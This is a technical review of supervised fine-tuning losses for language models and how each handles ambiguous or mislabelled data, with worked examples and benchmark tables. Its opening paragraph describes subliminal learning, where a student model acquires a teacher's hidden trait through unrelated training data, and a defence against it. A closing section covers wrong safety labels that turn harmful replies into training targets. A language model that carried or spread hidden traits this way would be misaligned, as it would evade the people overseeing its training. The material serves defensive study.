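A frozen reference model can partly defend against subliminal learning. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added a KL penalty toward the student's original distribution in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. The penalty was strong in the first of three passes through the data, then faded to zero. When students were trained on worked maths solutions from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, the penalty reduced the average rise in that animal's probability from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. Maths accuracy rose by an average of 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, but Llama-3-8B's gain fell by about 7 points. Applying the penalty late worked less well, probably because the student had already acquired the trait.

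In a simpler setting, Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained a small network to match a teacher only on extra outputs that don't represent any digit. The student still acquired the teacher's hidden trait, and the same kind of penalty weakened the signal but didn't prevent this.

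## Ambiguous data: what training settles on when several answers are right

Suppose a dataset contains many versions of the earlier question about the user's inbox. The recorded reply opens with "Sorry" in 60% of the examples and with "Please" in the other 40%, and both are good answers. Suppose also that the questions are so similar that the model gives them all the same next-token distribution, with all the probability on these two tokens. The two kinds of example then push the two probabilities in opposite directions, and the loss determines where they settle.

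### Where each loss comes to rest

Let d_k be the share of examples whose label is token k. The average gradient of the standard loss over these examples is p − d, so training settles when the model's probabilities p match the shares in the data, 0.60 and 0.40.

Losses with the token weight p_y^α rarely stop there. Their average over the data is (1 − Σ_k d_k p_k^α) / α. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one token to another makes no difference, so d_k × p_k^(α−1) has to be the same for every token. For α between 0 and 1, this gives

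p_k proportional to d_k^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.69 for "Sorry" and 0.31 for "Please". At α = 0.9 the exponent is 10, and "Sorry" ends with a probability of 0.98. At α = 1, which is DFT, moving any probability from "Please" to "Sorry" lowers the average loss, so "Sorry" ends at 1.

When α is above 1, the formula's stationary point becomes a tipping point. At α = 2, the tipping point is a probability of 0.40 for "Sorry". A model that starts above 0.40 ends up always writing "Sorry", and one that starts below it ends up always writing "Please", even though "Please" is the rarer label. At α = 10, the tipping point is 0.49, so the outcome depends far more on the starting model's preference than on the data.

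| Loss | Average target for "Sorry" at the first step, from 0.50 | Final probability of "Sorry", from 0.50 | Final probability of "Sorry", from 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard loss | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| α = 1 (DFT) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| α = 2 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second and third columns seem to contradict each other, because DFT has a softer target than the standard loss at the first step but produces a model that puts all its probability on one answer.

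Under the standard loss, examples labelled "Sorry" raise its logit by 0.6 × p("Please") on average, and examples labelled "Please" lower it by 0.4 × p("Sorry"). As "Sorry" becomes more likely, the upward pull weakens and the downward pull grows, until they balance at p("Sorry") = 0.60. DFT multiplies each pull by the probability of the example's own label, which gives 0.6 × p("Please") × p("Sorry") upward and 0.4 × p("Sorry") × p("Please") downward. The upward pull is always one and a half times the downward pull, so they shrink together and never balance. When p("Sorry") reaches 0.60, DFT's average target for it is 0.648, so training keeps raising it.

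The outcome also depends on where the weight comes from. EAFT's entropy weight is the same for both labels, so it cancels out and training settles at 0.60 and 0.40. If the weights come from a frozen reference model, each answer's probability at the stationary point is proportional to d_k times its reference probability. A reference that gives both answers equal probability leaves the result at 0.60 and 0.40, while one that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.80 raises the trained model's probability for "Sorry" to 0.86.

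DEFT adjusts α to the model's own distribution, and its balance point has no simple formula. Training that starts at 0.50 settles at about 0.74. If "Sorry" made up more than about 61% of the data, DEFT would have no balance point either, and training would move all the probability to "Sorry".

### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians study the same problem in forecasting. A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the stated probabilities and the outcome. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) calls a rule proper if reporting the true distribution minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Log loss is strictly proper.

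The loss 1 − p_y is not proper. If rain is 60% likely, a forecaster who says so has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while one who claims to be certain of rain has an average loss of only 0.40. The loss is the probability that a token drawn from the model differs from the label, as *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) notes for an equivalent family of losses. Always guessing the more likely outcome minimises that probability. This is a reasonable aim for a maths test, but it removes a good answer from the inbox example.

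In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, the paper that introduced DEFT, Wang and colleagues state a theorem that conflicts with this result. According to the theorem, the expected value of (1 − p_y^α)/α is lowest when the model reports the true distribution, and the minimum is

(1 − Σ_k d_k^(1+α)) / α

This is the Tsallis entropy. The formula correctly gives the expected loss for reporting the true distribution, but that isn't the minimum loss. At α = 1, the true distribution has a loss of 0.48, while putting all the probability on the likelier answer lowers it to 0.40. The theorem also fails at α = 0.5, where the loss is 0.565 for the true distribution and 0.558 for the sharper 0.69/0.31.

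The paper's appendix claims to restate the theorem but proves it for a different loss:

[1 − (1 + α) p_y^α + α Σ_k p_k^(1+α)] / α

At α = 1 this is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the prediction and the one-hot label. The average loss for reporting 0.60/0.40 is still 0.48, but the average loss for certainty is now 0.80. The extra sum penalises concentrated predictions. At 0.60/0.40, the rest of the loss pushes the logit of "Sorry" up by 0.096 and the extra sum pushes it down by the same amount.

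DEFT trains without that extra sum, so the corrected proof doesn't apply to it. DEFT's benchmark scores don't depend on the theorem, but the paper's account of α as a choice of which entropy to minimise relies on it, and that account doesn't hold for the loss DEFT uses.

No other function of p_y would fix this. For the model to match the data whatever the shares are, d_k × f′(d_k) must be the same for every token. With three or more tokens, this forces f′(p) to be proportional to 1/p, so f must be the log loss, up to scale and an added constant. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives the same result for forecasts with more than two options. With exactly two options, other functions also work, such as (1 − p_y)², but language models have larger vocabularies.

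A loss that uses the whole predicted distribution can take more forms. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) lists the Brier score and the spherical score, which is based on the angle between the predicted and true probability vectors. These scores are impractical for whole sentences because there are too many possible sentences to sum over. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) explains that training one token at a time avoids this problem. A loss can therefore give unlikely labels less influence, as the Brier score does, and still train the model to match the frequencies in the data.

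There can be good reasons to use an improper loss. With q = 1 − α, minimising (1 − p_y^α)/α is the same as maximising Lq-likelihood, a method from robust statistics. *LqRT* (2019) explains that this method gives outliers less weight. It also introduces bias, which *Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation* (2010) traces to fitting a distorted version of the true distribution. The same paper notes that with a large sample, ordinary maximum likelihood is at least as accurate as any other estimator. *Being Properly Improper* (2021) deliberately uses the distortion to undo damage to the labels. If the "Please" replies were errors, sharpening toward "Sorry" would correct for them.

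### When each prompt has only one recorded answer

Real datasets seldom repeat a prompt. If a question appears once, with the label "Sorry", minimising the standard loss on that question alone puts all the probability on "Sorry". The 60/40 balance depends on similar questions sharing parameters, and a model that trains long enough on too little data can memorise each answer separately. Because log loss is proper, it guarantees the right diversity, but only in the limit of enough data.

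*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the probability that two independent samples are identical. For a single token this is Σ_k p_k², or 0.52 for the inbox data. Dividing the model's value by the data's gives a collision ratio, which is above 1 if the model's samples match each other more often than the data's do. It would be 1.10 for a model with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31, and 1.92 for one that always writes "Sorry".

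They also split the expected excess into three parts: the variance between training runs, the squared bias, and a term that can be positive or negative depending on how the bias lines up with the data. Suppose each run memorises a single randomly chosen label. Then 60% of the runs end at "Sorry" and 40% at "Please", so the average over runs is exactly right and the bias is zero. Yet each model has a ratio of 1.92, and all the excess comes from variance.

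They prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(data‖model), so a model that fits the data's distribution closely enough can't be much more repetitive than the data. They tested this by fine-tuning four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with the standard loss on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

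This is good evidence that the standard loss does not inherently destroy diversity. However, the data was unusually helpful because many people had answered the same questions. An SFT dataset with one polished answer per prompt doesn't show the model how varied good answers can be. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also shows the effect of the data. It followed a "Think" and an "Instruct" model through the same three stages of training. The Think model lost most of its diversity during SFT, and the Instruct model lost most of its diversity during DPO.

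### Counting lost alternatives with repeated samples

A common test for lost alternatives is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If each sample has a chance s of being correct, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − s)^k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time scores only 30% on pass@1 but 99.7% on pass@16.

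In *LP-SFT*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of maths, code and general instructions. They compared existing losses with their own, LP-SFT, which adds a term to protect plausible alternatives. They tested the resulting models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval+, a programming benchmark.

| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@16 | HumanEval+ pass@1 | HumanEval+ pass@10 |
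| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 69.50 | 89.40 | 77.74 | 93.32 |
| Standard loss | 51.60 | 85.80 | 58.26 | 88.49 |
| DFT | 40.12 | 62.20 | 65.95 | 71.48 |
| GEM | 47.89 | 85.80 | 55.79 | 86.26 |
| LP-SFT | 64.20 | 89.20 | 74.66 | 90.25 |

The code columns match what the stationary points predict. DFT scores almost eight points higher than the standard loss with one attempt, but 17 points lower with ten because its extra attempts mostly repeat the first. In mathematics, DFT does worse even with a single attempt, whereas it raised accuracy in other experiments. These models were trained for three passes through the data, which gave them more time to approach DFT's stationary point, but the starting model and data also differed.

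Wang and colleagues also measured the loss of alternatives directly. They took tokens to which the original model gave a probability of at least 0.05 and counted how many fell below 0.001 after fine-tuning on general instructions. The standard loss eliminated 3.7% to 13.3% of these tokens, depending on the model, while DFT eliminated about 70% and LP-SFT eliminated 0.8% to 1.8%.

DFT seems to lose alternative answers largely because of the feedback in its weights. With the frozen weights that *PriFT* recommends, pass@16 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 14.76 points. Freezing alone wasn't enough, and frozen weights from a model already trained with DFT on 2,000 examples worked clearly worse. This fits the stationary point above, because a reference model that DFT has already sharpened passes on its lopsided preferences.

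### Preserving the shape of the alternatives

LP-SFT keeps the standard loss and adds a penalty in two steps. The first takes the reference model's ten most likely tokens and removes the label from the list. The second rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1, for the reference and for the current model, and penalises the KL divergence between the two. The gradient of the penalty on an alternative k is

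μ × (p_k / P − ref_k / R)

where P and R are the total probabilities that the current model and the reference give to the alternatives, and μ sets the strength, normally 1. The penalty has no gradient on the label or on tokens outside the list.

In the running example, the reference's probabilities for "Here", "You" and "Please" are 0.67, 0.28 and 0.06 when rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose training has raised "Sorry" to 0.80 and left the other three at 0.19, 0.009 and 0.001. Those three rescale to 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005, so the penalty's gradient is 0.28 for "Here", −0.23 for "You" and −0.05 for "Please". The penalty therefore lowers "Here" and raises the other two, without opposing the rise of "Sorry".

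Both steps are necessary, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. With μ = 1 and three tokens that are equally likely under the reference, removing the label from the list and rescaling the remaining probabilities lets the label's probability rise to 1. If the label stays on the list, training stops at 0.67, because the penalty pulls the label's probability back toward its original value. If the label is removed but the probabilities aren't rescaled, training stops at 0.60, because the penalty then pushes more total probability onto the alternatives.

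The guarantee for the label applies when a position always has the same label. With mixed labels, the penalty changes the result. In the earlier example, where "divide", "let" and "we" were equally likely, suppose the data has "divide" 60% of the time, "let" 40% and "we" never. The standard loss settles at 0.60, 0.40 and 0. LP-SFT settles at about 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18, giving almost a fifth of the probability to a word that never appears in the data. That is an improvement here because "we" is a good continuation, but LP-SFT would preserve one of the original model's mistakes in the same way.

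How much LP-SFT helps therefore depends on the quality of the original model. In the table above, every loss left Qwen3-14B worse than before fine-tuning, and LP-SFT mostly limited the damage. When the training data was only mathematics, the standard loss reached a pass@16 of 90.80 on MATH-500, slightly above LP-SFT's 90.20, so training with it had removed hardly any useful alternatives. Llama-3.1-8B started at a pass@1 of 8.64 and had much more to learn. The standard loss raised its pass@1 to 31.67, compared with 25.42 for LP-SFT, and also gave a higher pass@16, 70.00 compared with 66.20.

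### Flatter predictions without a reference model

GEM, short for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization, changes which tokens lose probability to the label. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the standard gradient p − one-hot with

c − one-hot, where c_k is proportional to p_k^(1/β)

For β below 1, the distribution c is a sharpened version of the model's own distribution. At the paper's setting of β = 0.7, the running example has c = (0.72, 0.21, 0.06, 0.02). This loss pushes "Here" down harder than the standard loss does, but it pushes "Please" down by only 0.02 instead of 0.05. The implied target is (−0.12, 0.04, 1.04, 0.03), which is signed because its first entry is negative.

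On mixed data, training stops when c equals d, so p is proportional to d^β. For the inbox question this gives 0.57 and 0.43, slightly flatter than the data. Label smoothing also flattens the distribution, but it gives some probability to every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues prove GEM's result for data in which every token has some chance of being the label. With a single recorded label, GEM still ends at the one-hot target, but more slowly than the standard loss. When the label has reached 0.95 and one alternative has the other 0.05, the gradient lowering that alternative's probability is 0.05 under the standard loss and 0.015 under GEM.

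In the GEM paper's test on Llama-3.1-8B, GEM raised pass@100 on the HumanEval programming problems from 75.5 to 82.5, with almost no change in single-attempt accuracy. In the LP-SFT experiments, the gain for the same model and training data was smaller, from 59.12 to 62.84 in pass@10 on HumanEval+, and there was no gain for Qwen3-14B in the table above.

Rewarding entropy directly, a more obvious way to keep a model diverse, pulls every position toward a uniform distribution, even where only one number or name is right. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning While Staying Curious* and found that a small reward barely raised entropy, while a large one made training unstable. Their method, CurioSFT, uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher and raises its temperature, which divides all the logits by a number above 1. At 1.5, the highest temperature they allow, the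 running example becomes (0.49, 0.27, 0.15, 0.09), with the tokens in the same order. CurioSFT raises the temperature most where the teacher is already uncertain, to keep facts fixed.

The published formula compares the two models' probabilities for one token at each position. If that token is the label, the teacher's ranking of the alternatives does not affect the gradient. The teacher would only change the label's weight. For "Sorry", the weight would rise to 1 + log(0.148/0.10) = 1.39, whereas DFT lowers the weight of unlikely labels.

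Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning after SFT, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes writes it. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different losses, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each copy.

| Loss used in SFT | Entropy after SFT | Maths average after SFT | Maths average after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
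| Standard loss | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 |

Entropy alone doesn't explain the last column. GEM had by far the highest entropy but finished behind Proximal SFT, whose entropy was barely higher than that of the standard loss. The original model had an entropy of 0.15 and a maths average of 21.2, so in this case standard SFT made it both more accurate and less certain. CurioSFT's advantage over the standard loss after reinforcement learning was smaller on two other models, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

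## Noisy data: how much trust a possibly wrong label deserves

Both recorded replies to the inbox question were good, but real datasets also contain mistakes, and a label to which the model gives a low probability may be one of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT may work because data that is hard to fit is more likely to be noise, and DFT mostly ignores such data. How the mistakes arise determines whether a trust as low as p_y is justified.

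### Trust from a noise model

Suppose the token the writer intended is a random draw from the model's own distribution p. With probability ε, a mistake replaces it in the dataset with a draw from a noise distribution n. The dataset can then contain the token y for two reasons. Either the writer intended it, which has probability (1 − ε)p_y, or a mistake put it there, which has probability εn_y. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is genuine is

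trust = (1 − ε)p_y / ((1 − ε)p_y + εn_y)

The denominator is the total probability of finding y in the dataset. Its negative logarithm is the natural loss for this model of the data:

loss = −log((1 − ε)p_y + εn_y)

The slope of this loss with respect to p_y is −(1 − ε) / ((1 − ε)p_y + εn_y). Multiplying it by −p_y gives the token weight, which equals the trust above. The rest of the target goes to the model's own distribution. Unlike the trust that Xie and colleagues take from a Beta distribution, this trust follows from assumptions about the errors.

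The table assumes 5% of the labels are mistakes. Random errors are uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so n_y is 0.00002. Plausible errors fall on the observed token half the time, as happens when annotators keep making the same mistake.

| p_y | Trust, random errors | Trust, plausible errors | DFT's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
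| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Random errors give little reason to distrust a label, because a random draw picks a given token only once in 50,000 times. Even if half of all labels were random, a label with p_y = 0.001 would deserve a trust of 0.98. Plausible errors reduce trust far more, so the kind of error matters as much as the error rate.

DFT discounts labels much more than either noise model does. For "Sorry", which has probability 0.10, the formula gives a trust as low as DFT's weight of 0.10 only if mistakes have replaced at least 47% of the labels, and 47% is enough only if every mistake produces "Sorry". Adam largely cancels a factor that all tokens share, so the tokens' relative weights matter more than their absolute weights. As p_y falls from 0.10 to 0.001, DFT's weight falls by a factor of 100, while the trust falls by a factor of 22 under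 plausible errors and by 0.1% under random ones.

The noise-model loss also leads to a different final distribution from the standard loss or DFT. In the inbox example, suppose "Sorry" and "Please" are the right replies in 60% and 40% of cases, but 5% of the records wrongly contain "Here". The dataset then has 57% "Sorry", 38% "Please" and 5% "Here". The standard loss reproduces those shares, including the errors, and DFT ends with "Sorry" every time. With the correct ε and n, the noise-model loss settles at 60% "Sorry", 40% "Please" and 0% "Here", because it fits the mixture of p and n to the data instead of fitting p alone. But if "Here" were a rare correct reply, the data would look the same and the loss would still remove it.

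### When the model is a poor judge

The derivation assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 0.10 are right about 10% of the time. A pretrained model may be well calibrated for ordinary text but badly calibrated for the answers developers want. Suppose "Sorry" is the right opening for 95% of requests about counterfeiting, but the model gives it a probability of 0.10. Under plausible assumptions about label errors, the label deserves a trust of 0.97, but the formula gives it 0.79.

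*Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises the same problem for biomedical content under DFT. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their weights for whole answers can only be as good as the underlying model. A noise model has the same weakness, but less so when errors are rare or widely scattered.

Training also changes p. If the probability of a mistaken label rises from 0.01 to 0.10, perhaps because of updates on similar examples, the label's trust under plausible errors rises from 0.28 to 0.79. The noise-model loss slows the memorising of errors but doesn't prevent it, because when a prompt has only one recorded answer, the loss is still lowest when p_y is 1.

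### What classification research had already tried

Image classification researchers dealt with wrong labels well before chatbot fine-tuning existed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* credits Ghosh and colleagues (2017) and Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) with noise-tolerant losses, and Patrini and colleagues (2017) with correcting the loss for known label error rates.

One such loss is the mean absolute error, which for a one-hot label is proportional to 1 − p_y. Its tolerance comes from a simple sum. Over all V possible labels, the losses 1 − p_k add up to V − 1, whatever the model predicts. In the running example they are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, which add up to 3, and they would still add up to 3 if the model were certain of "Here". Now let a uniformly random label replace the true one with probability ε. The average loss becomes

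(1 − ε)(1 − p_true) + ε(V − 1)/V

The second term is constant, so the noise shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction, and the minimum stays where it would be with clean labels.

The standard loss lacks this protection. The sum of −log p_k over all labels is 7.20 in the running example and 5.55 for an even spread, so random labels pull the model toward the even spread. On average, this has exactly the same effect as label smoothing with λ = ε.

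DFT has the same gradient as 1 − p_y, so it tolerates the same label errors. But the proof of that tolerance covers uniform errors, which matter least with a large vocabulary. At a 5% uniform error rate, a label with p_y = 0.01 deserves a trust of 0.66 if there are ten classes and 0.9999 if there are 50,000 tokens. If errors concentrate on one wrong token and outnumber the right answer, training on 1 − p_y teaches the model the wrong token.

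Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between the two losses. Wang and colleagues identify it in the DEFT paper as the family (1 − p_y^α)/α for α between 0 and 1. It gives up exact tolerance to learn more from unlikely labels. At α = 0.5, a label at 0.01 has a weight of 0.10, ten times its weight under DFT. With four tokens, the sum of the losses over all labels varies between 4 and 6, so random labels pull the model toward an even spread, but the pull is limited, whereas the sum has no upper limit under the standard loss.

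Loss correction uses more detailed information, in the form of a noise matrix M. The entry M_jk is the chance that a true token j appears in the dataset as k. The corrected loss is

−log Σ_j p_j M_jy

and the rule Q = p − g gives its target:

Q_j = p_j M_jy / Σ_i p_i M_iy

This is the probability that j was the true token, given that the dataset says y. The noise model above is the special case in which mistakes don't depend on the true token. With a full matrix, the residual can go to particular tokens. Suppose annotators record 5% of true "Here" replies as "Sorry", always record true "Sorry" replies correctly, and never record the other two tokens as "Sorry". The target in the running example is then (0.23, 0, 0.77, 0). All the probability not given to "Sorry" goes to "Here", the only token that annotators mistake for "Sorry".

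The matrix is hard to fill in because, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries, which may differ from one context to the next. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied the problem on a much smaller scale, training small models to find names in text using labels written by language models. Robust losses worked best when they matched the labelling model's own pattern of errors. The labelling models shared no common error pattern, and measuring each model's pattern requires a small set of clean labels.

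Bootstrapping needs no error rates because it mixes a fixed share of the model's own prediction into every label. If a stop-gradient is applied to the prediction, this is equivalent to giving every token the same constant weight. Without the stop-gradient, training also makes the model more confident in its existing predictions. Another version mixes in only the model's most likely token, which gives a target of (0.20, 0, 0.80, 0) in the running example if the label keeps 80%. None of these versions identifies which labels are likely to be wrong.

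OverTone, a more recent method for language models, mixes the model's prediction into the target only if the label would still be the most likely token in the mixture. Otherwise it keeps the one-hot target. Unlikely labels therefore keep full trust and likely ones lose some, which is the reverse of what a noise model implies. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths solutions. Its accuracy on competition problems was 35.58% with OverTone and 54.83% with the standard loss.

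### An early version for language models

The noise-model weight, up to a constant factor, appeared in language modelling by another route. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, started from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Unlike the KL divergence, it never exceeds 1, so a few strange examples can't dominate it. Their method, TaiLr, approximates this distance with the token weight

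w = p_y / (γ + (1 − γ)p_y)

This weight equals the trust from the noise model divided by 1 − γ when γ/(1 − γ) equals εn_y/(1 − ε). The 5% of plausible errors in the table correspond to a γ of about 0.026. The weight is always 1 at γ = 0, as in standard training, and p_y at γ = 1, as in DFT. DFT is therefore the limit of the noise model in which almost every label is wrong.

The best γ differed greatly between tasks. For German-to-English translation it was about 0.1, which gives a label at p_y = 0.01 a weight of 0.09. For story writing it was about 0.00001, which gives a label at p_y = 0.001 a weight of 0.99, and quality fell quickly as γ approached 1. Ji and colleagues recommend a smaller γ for data with higher entropy. That makes sense for stories, where an unexpected word is usually the writer's free choice.

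They also tested TaiLr on news summaries known to contain annotation errors. With BART-base, a small pretrained model, the standard loss scored 35.70 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Discarding the examples with the highest loss gave 35.85, and TaiLr gave 36.24. These gains are small, and nobody had marked which summaries were wrong, so the test can't show whether those were the ones TaiLr ignored.

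### Training on labels that are wrong on purpose

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* added known errors to training data, and its results support the view that the kind of error matters. Flipped sentiment labels badly damaged Qwen2's accuracy, but replacing 40% of its reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered its translation score only from 44.80 to 42.68. When there are two labels, every error supports the same wrong answer, whereas unrelated sentences rarely agree with each other. Accuracy and translation scores are on different scales, though, and unrelated answers lowered the question-answering score considerably, from 68.00 to 49.72.

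In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted a small model's errors into six types, inserted them into correct school maths solutions and carried each error through to the end. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from zero to 100%, the average accuracy of OLMo-2-1B after SFT fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. Reinforcement learning on the original problems then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, almost the same as when it followed clean SFT. Wrong labels therefore do less lasting harm when a later training stage can check the answers.

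Their examples also show a weakness in judging one token at a time. In one solution, a step should compute 12 × 3/2 = 18, but it multiplies by 2 instead of dividing and gets 72, which becomes the final answer. Only the wrong operator looks suspicious, because 72 is the correct product given the text before it. A capable model therefore gives 72 a high probability, and the noise model assigns it almost full trust.

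Both of these studies trained with a single loss, so they can't show which loss copes best. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, compared the standard loss with a noise model. Their task was answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter. For K options, the loss is

−log(β p_y + (1 − β)/K)

This is the loss derived above, with ε = 1 − β and uniform errors over the K options. REALM learns a separate β for each annotator during training and requires only a record of who supplied each label. In the main simulations, three annotators each labelled a third of the questions. The table gives average accuracy over five question sets for Flan-T5 Large, an older model with 780 million parameters, when errors were spread evenly over the wrong options.

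| Accuracy of the three annotators | Share of wrong labels | Standard loss | REALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 37% | 63.87 | 67.17 |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 55.78 | 64.39 |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 63% | 47.10 | 64.35 |

With entirely correct labels, the standard loss scored 70.66. REALM recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, but one question set inflates its lead in the last row. Each question in that set has only two options, so an annotator who is right 10% of the time picks the wrong one 90% of the time. The model trained with the standard loss learned to pick the wrong option too, and scored 26.27 on the set. Without that set, REALM's lead shrinks from 17 points to 9.

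REALM assumes uniform errors, but it also kept a lead when that assumption was false. The lead was 19 points when most errors fell on one particular wrong option, and about 5 points when each annotator's errors followed a fixed rule. Knowing which annotators are unreliable evidently helps even when the model of their mistakes is wrong.

For an annotator who was right half the time, REALM learned a β of 0.33 on a dataset with four options and 0.39 on one with five. β excludes lucky guesses, so the formula predicts 0.33 and 0.375. These two estimates are therefore more accurate than Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest when they treat them as rough estimates of 0.5. On two other datasets the estimates were much too high, at 0.71 and 0.82.

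Knowing which annotator gave a label adds information that p_y lacks. With four options, a label at p_y = 0.10 deserves a trust of 0.72 if it came from the annotator who is right 90% of the time, and 0.17 if it came from the one who is right half the time. DFT would give both labels a weight of 0.10.

REALM also did well on labels from real crowdworkers. When the task was to identify personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment, it raised the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model from 84.7% to 92.4%. The labels came from a mix of the most and least reliable workers, which favours the method. On a dataset whose trained annotators were about equally good, it made almost no difference. On a set of 450 medical questions, its advantage shrank from 6.7 points to 1.0 after about 140 passes through the data, and both REALM and the baseline got worse, as you would expect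 if the noise model only delays memorisation.

These experiments provide little evidence about long answers, where errors can take many more forms and datasets seldom record who wrote each token. The main tests of DFT and DEFT used existing datasets unchanged, so their scores don't measure how many wrong labels each method ignored.

### Telling errors from free choices of wording

When there is no information about the annotators, some methods compare p_y with the entropy of the model's prediction, because a low p_y is weaker evidence that the label is wrong when many words would fit.

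Yu and colleagues' method, RankTuner, makes this comparison with ranks. It sorts the tokens by probability and compares the label's position with the average position of a token drawn from the model. In the running example, "Sorry" is third and the average is 1.6, so the label is less likely than a typical draw. A formula based on p_y and the entropy then turns this gap into a factor that multiplies the token weight. The factor is about 6.2 for a label with probability 0.01 when a single other token has 0.99, but only 1.1 for a label with probability 0.05 in the middle of twenty almost equally likely tokens.

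RankTuner puts extra weight on tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the label, while EAFT and DEFT give them almost no weight. Probability and entropy aren't enough to determine which weighting is right, because both measure only the model's predictions, not whether the label is correct.

In the noise model, trust depends only on p_y, ε and n_y. Entropy helps only if it indicates how often mistakes happen at a position or where they tend to land. For example, a mistake among twenty synonyms might land on any of them, so n_y is about 0.05, and a label at p_y = 0.05 deserves a trust of 0.95. If a common mistake gives n_y = 0.5, a label with the same p_y deserves a trust of 0.66.

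Yu and colleagues tested how highly different scores rank noisy tokens. They took 1,000 maths solutions, inserted an irrelevant sentence into 100 of them and ranked every token by each score. Ranking by entropy put 55% of the inserted tokens in the top tenth, compared with 40% for −log p_y and 26% for RankTuner's score. A random ranking would put 10% there. They didn't train a model on the corrupted solutions. DFT would do well on this test because it gives unlikely tokens the least weight.

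Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on ordinary maths solutions with RankTuner, averaged 37.3 over five benchmarks with one attempt and 63.3 with sixteen, compared with 34.6 and 53.8 when trained with DFT. TALR, which uses only the label's probability but adjusts the strength of the weighting to the training batch, scored 37.5 and 59.9. Adding entropy, as RankTuner does, seems to have preserved more alternative solutions without improving the first attempt. RankTuner also requires a choice before training. Yu and colleagues multiply its factor by p_y for maths data, where they expect unlikely labels to be mostly noise, and leave it unchanged for general data, where they expect them to be mostly knowledge.

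## Teaching safe behaviour from wrong, disputed or unfamiliar labels

Many safety datasets contain verdicts on whole replies, such as "safe" or "unsafe". These verdicts determine the training targets when developers use them to choose demonstrations, for example by fine-tuning only on replies marked safe. One wrong verdict can then do more damage than a misprint. If an annotator marks counterfeiting instructions as safe, every token in them becomes a one-hot target. Most of those tokens are also quite likely given the text before them, so a loss that down-weights unlikely labels would down-weight few of them.

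### How many safety labels are wrong

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used an algorithm to audit 11 sets of safety labels and corrected 6.16% of the labels on average. The corrected share was 4.5% for SafeRLHF, 7.0% for BeaverTails, 12.4% for Anthropic's Red-Team data and 15.1% for its Harmless data. In BeaverTails, for example, a reply telling the user that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books was labelled "unsafe".

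People checked only some of the corrections. The audit also relies on the assumption that texts with similar meanings should have the same label, which is least reliable for borderline requests. For example, questions about blowing up a balloon and blowing up a building look alike but need different answers.

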